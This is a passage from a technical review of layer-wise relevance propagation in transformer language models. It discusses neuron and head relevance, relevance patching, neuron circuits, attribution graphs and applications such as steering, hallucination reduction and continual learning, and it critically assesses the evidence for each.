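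Standard attention does not allow this regrouping. The softmax acts on the product of queries and keys, so the model has to compute that product before it uses the values. You et al. acknowledge that the softmax prevents a direct test in real transformers, and they say only that standard attention may have a similar problem. For most current language models, the experiment is therefore a reason for caution about the equal split, but it is not evidence of an error in their attention layers.

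Expert layers are a more realistic concern. In Mixtral, an expert's output contains a product of gate and signal, and a router weight multiplies that output. A program could instead multiply the gate by the router weight and get the same result. The router weight would receive half of the relevance in the first case and a quarter in the second. Since the softmax remainder absorbs part of what the router weight receives, the choice can change a token's total relevance.

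If LRP explains a network's computation, two networks that use different intermediate features may deserve different explanations. This argument is a weak defense of AttnLRP when the networks differ only in the order of a multiplication, which programmers usually choose for speed.

CP-LRP avoids the problem in linear attention if it holds the queries and keys constant, because all the relevance then goes to the values, whichever product the program computes first. AttnLRP would also stop depending on the order if it treated the three factors as one operation and gave each a third of the relevance. You and colleagues suggest a broader version, in which relevance passes through a larger part of the attention block in a single step.

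## Relevance of neurons, heads and circuits inside language models

The backward pass that produces token scores also assigns relevance to the neurons and attention heads it passes through. In small models, these internal scores predict quite accurately what happens when one activation replaces another. They have also helped researchers find small groups of neurons that control a model's answer. Several applications from 2026 report useful results, but most lack the comparison that would show whether LRP was responsible.

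### Scores for neurons and heads

A neuron's relevance, like an input's, is its value multiplied by the derivative of the explained output with respect to that value in the modified model. An attention head's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its output entries. Backpropagation already computes these derivatives, so the user only has to store them.

Switching off neurons one at a time would take about 459,000 forward passes for the feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

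Relevance scores from different layers overlap. If a neuron in layer 3 affects the output only through a neuron in layer 10, both can have a relevance of 2, but these are the same 2 units, measured at two stages of the computation. Adding them would count the contribution twice.

Under CP-LRP, a neuron that matters only because it changes later queries or keys gets no relevance.

### From "Arctic" to a candy store

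Achtibat and colleagues use neuron relevance to find out what a neuron does and then to change the model's answer:

1. Rank the neurons by their relevance for one prediction.
2. Collect the texts that activate a highly ranked neuron most strongly.
3. Run AttnLRP backward from that neuron's activation, instead of from a logit, to see which words activated it.
4. Switch the neuron off or amplify it, and observe the output.

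The neurons of interest are those just after the activation function of a feed-forward layer. Each one adds a fixed vector to the token's vector, scaled by the neuron's activation. Multiplying this fixed vector by the model's unembedding matrix shows which next tokens the neuron promotes.

In one example, the small language model Phi-1.5 continues "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons for this prediction was number 3948 in layer 17. The Wikipedia summaries that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and the neuron promotes tokens such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". For "Children love to eat sugar and", which the model continues with "sweets", the most relevant neuron was number 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about candy.

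The team then switched off neuron 3948, strongly amplified neuron 5687 and prompted the model with "Ice bears live in the". It continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

This confirms that neuron 5687 can push the model toward candy. It is much weaker evidence about neuron 3948, because a strongly amplified candy neuron might have overridden "Arctic" anyway. A better test would be to switch off neuron 3948 alone, on many prompts about cold places, and compare the effect with that of switching off other equally active neurons. One could also find a candy neuron without relevance scores, by searching the neurons' fixed vectors for those that promote candy words.

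### Estimating the effect of a swap

Activation patching is a more systematic way to test a model's parts. It runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in the first run with its value from the second, and records how the output changes. Every activation needs a separate run, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (a_new − a) · ∂f/∂a

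Relevance patching (RelP), the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the derivative with the LRP coefficient ρ, the number that gives the relevance when multiplied by the activation, R(a) = a · ρ:

effect ≈ (a_new − a) · ρ

Both estimates need two forward passes and one backward pass for all activations together.

Attribution patching and RelP can give different estimates for the activation function SiLU. If its input is −2 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, the swap raises its output from −0.24 to 1.76, an increase of 2.0. The gradient at −2 is −0.09, so attribution patching predicts a decrease of 0.36. The LRP coefficient is 0.12, so RelP predicts an increase of 0.48, which has the right sign but is too small. This coefficient is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point, so the estimate is exact only when the new input is zero.

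Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real swaps on 100 pairs of prompts. As in the name task of *Matryoshka Attribution*, the model has to name the person who receives an object, and the second prompt exchanges the two names. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the real effects, listing attribution patching first and RelP second. The middle columns cover the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers, and the last column covers the token vectors that the residual connections carry.

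| Model | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
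| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP is better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the improvement is largest for feed-forward outputs. For attention outputs, ordinary gradients already work well in most of the models. RelP's estimates are only moderately accurate on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model tested, so it is worth verifying the top-ranked parts of a large model with real swaps. Even when the correlation is high, the estimated effects may be the wrong size.

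Rezaei Jafari and colleagues include constant attention weights in their rules for transformers, but these experiments used ordinary gradients through attention. GPT-2 and Pythia also have no gates, so the improvement in those models comes only from the constant normalization scale and the identity rule for activation functions. This is strong evidence for those two rules, but not for any particular treatment of attention.

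### Circuits of feed-forward neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that accounts for some behavior. A common test replaces everything outside the circuit with its average activation over many texts and measures how much of the behavior remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures the behavior, for example as the difference between two logits, and "nothing" means that every part is set to its average activation. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing intact and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test, called completeness, sets the circuit's parts to their average activations and leaves the rest of the model intact. A complete circuit scores close to 0.

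Researchers have often built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 such features explained most of Pythia-70M's subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that neurons are much better units for circuits when their activations are measured before the feed-forward layer's final matrix. Earlier comparisons used the layer's output, after that matrix has mixed the neurons together. Switching to the earlier activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

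They also replaced integrated gradients with a version of RelP that holds the attention weights constant and splits relevance equally at gates, which needed one backward pass instead of 10. With this version, about 200 neurons (counted separately at each token position) were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on four kinds of subject–verb sentences. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per kind and tested the circuits on 40 others.

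This is good evidence that the scores identify the right neurons, because the test runs the original model, without the simplifications used to compute the scores. But the test replaces only feed-forward neurons and leaves all the attention heads working, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism.

RelP's advantage is less clear for larger parts of a model. On a benchmark for ranking connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers, Arora and colleagues measured the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1. Even RelP's best-performing variant only tied with ordinary gradients at 0.08, while a random ranking scored 0.74. *Matryoshka Attribution*, which Arora also co-wrote, found that RelP with constant attention weights did much worse than AttnLRP, but its measure rewards faithfulness above 1, which the distance measure penalizes.

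### A circuit for the capital of Texas

A circuit also needs connections between its neurons. Arora and colleagues use the same calculation as the ε-rule to find how much of a neuron's relevance comes from an earlier neuron. They block the paths through other feed-forward neurons so that the score measures only the direct effect. Circuits with about a tenth of the candidate connections kept over 80% of the agreement behavior.

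The team then examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including neurons for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. Rescaling the activations of any group except the "state" group changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

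The researchers chose both the neurons and the scaling factors for this example, so it is mainly an illustration. A second experiment is more convincing because it rescaled a single neuron across 50 such questions. The neuron belongs to the group for naming a capital, and rescaling it could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

### Attribution graphs and constant attention

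The Dallas question comes from Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which map the steps between a prompt and an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) replaces the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network with sparse features. The method fixes the attention weights and the normalization scale at their values for the prompt, so the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The transcoder does not reproduce the feed-forward layers perfectly, so the graph contains error terms. Neuron circuits avoid these errors, but even a moderately complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

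All the methods in the next table hold the normalization scale constant. They differ in which parts they score, how they handle attention, and what reference point they use for a contribution.

| Method | Parts scored | Attention weights | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP neuron ranking | neurons | relevance passes through the softmax | zero |
| RelP, swap experiments | layer outputs and token vectors | ordinary gradients | second prompt |
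| Neuron circuits | feed-forward neurons | constant | second prompt or zero |
| Attribution graphs | transcoder features | constant | zero |

Because the attention weights are held constant, a graph can show that information about Texas reached the end of the prompt and supported "Austin", but it cannot show why the attention heads retrieved that information. CP-LRP has the same limitation. To explain the retrieval, researchers need a method that scores queries and keys, or experiments that intervene on the attention heads.

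### Choosing neurons to steer

An application can succeed even if its relevance scores are inaccurate, so to show that LRP helped, an experiment must replace only the LRP scores with another kind of score. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. Their method makes a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without instructions or examples in the prompt.

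They compare activations on prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. They estimate the effect of each entry of the attention heads' outputs, which they also call a neuron, by multiplying the average difference by an LRP-modified gradient, as in relevance patching. They select the neurons with the largest estimated effects and then repeatedly adjust the selection and the strength of each change.

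The table shows their accuracy averaged over two groups of tasks and three models. The first two rows omit the repeated adjustment and differ only in the gradient.

| Method | 64 neurons | 2,560 to 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| LRP-modified gradients | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| LRP-modified gradients with repeated adjustment | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement comes from the adjustment. With 64 neurons, the LRP gradients were better in three of the six combinations of model and task group and worse in the other three, although Ernst and colleagues describe their contribution as consistent. When they changed the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects one at a time, some of the changes lowered the correct logit. A single linear estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing neurons, but the neurons it ranks highest need testing.

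### Reducing hallucinations during generation

Models that take images or sound as input sometimes describe things that are not there, perhaps because they rely too much on the text. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to counter this while the model writes its answer. Their method, LIME, computes the relevance R_i of every input token for the next output token. It then adjusts the keys and values in all layers to reduce

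−(1/|P|) · Σ_{i∈P} log [ exp(R_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(R_k/τ) ]

where P is the set of image or sound tokens, k runs over all input tokens and τ is a constant. The loss falls as relevance moves from text tokens to image or sound tokens. A second term keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. LIME usually takes seven optimization steps for each output token and then discards the changes, so it makes generation slower.

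On questions about whether an object appears in a picture, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. When the same model described pictures, the share of sentences that mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. In two other models, hallucinations fell while the share of real objects mentioned rose.

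These results show that LIME is useful, but not that AttnLRP's scores are right. The adjustment might work just as well with attention weights or plain gradients in place of relevance. An increase in image relevance is also weak evidence, since LIME optimizes it directly.

The location of the relevance is more informative. The share of image relevance inside the box around the object in question rose from 27% to 35%, even though the loss treats all image tokens alike and is lowest when their relevance is equal. Allouche and Keshet argue that because LRP conserves relevance, LIME can only redistribute it. This is not quite true of AttnLRP, because changing the keys also changes how much relevance the softmax remainder absorbs.

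### Protecting weights during continual learning

A model that learns several tasks in sequence often gets worse at the earlier ones. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by protecting the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They extend LRP to the model's weights by setting aside any bias's share of a linear layer's relevance and splitting the rest equally between the layer's input and its weight matrix.

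The method rescales each weight's relevance to a maximum of 1, sets negative values to zero, and takes the weight's highest value over all earlier tasks as its score. It then multiplies the weight's training gradient by 1 minus this score, so a weight with a score of 0.8 receives 20% of its usual gradient.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks, including summarization, code completion and science questions. Their method had an average score of 41.99, compared with 36.45 for ordinary sequential training. It also had the best average in two more experiments on another dataset. For GPT-2, their table shows it ahead on five of ten tasks and tied on one, although they write that it was best on nine.

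The experiments do not test whether relevance identifies the right weights. Any gate of this kind reduces the updates, and smaller updates alone can reduce forgetting. Running the same gate with random or gradient-based scores would separate the two effects. One baseline, EWC, uses a different measure of importance, but it penalizes changes to important weights instead of scaling their gradients. It also scored zero on two of the seven tasks, which suggests it was poorly tuned.

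The relevance calculation also uses the unstable identity rule at the softmax. Rescaling the relevances with logarithms limits the effect of extreme values, but if one weight in a matrix had a relevance of one million, a weight with a relevance of 1 would still get a score of only 0.05 and almost no protection.

### Which parts of a prompt shape generated code

In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use AttnLRP to study prompts that ask a language model to write an optimization algorithm. The prompts contain a task description, an existing algorithm with its performance score, and a short strategy instruction to refine that algorithm or create a new one. For each token of the generated code, they took the absolute relevance of every prompt token and rescaled these values to sum to 1. They then averaged them over all code tokens and over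 the tokens in each part of the prompt.

The table gives these averages in thousandths, for five optimization problems.

| Model | Example code | Strategy | Task description | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.68 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
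| Gemma 3 27B | 1.02 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the example code and the strategy have the strongest influence in all six models. The table supports this for only three, since the task description ranks above the strategy in the other three. The low relevance of the performance score is more consistent across models.

The averages measure influence per token, so a long piece of code can have far more total relevance than a one-line strategy with a higher average. Absolute values also count evidence for and against a code token equally. The rescaling leaves out the code the model has already written, which probably influences the next token strongly.

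The team used this analysis to design a search method that gives the model established algorithms as examples. It had the best average rank among seven methods in five of six combinations of language model and benchmark. But the other six methods started from a simple random search, so the result mainly shows that good examples help.

In a separate experiment, starting the search from different example algorithms changed how it progressed. This confirms that the example code matters, but not that it matters more than the other parts of the prompt. Removing or rewriting one part at a time and measuring how much the generated code changes would test the relevance ranking directly.
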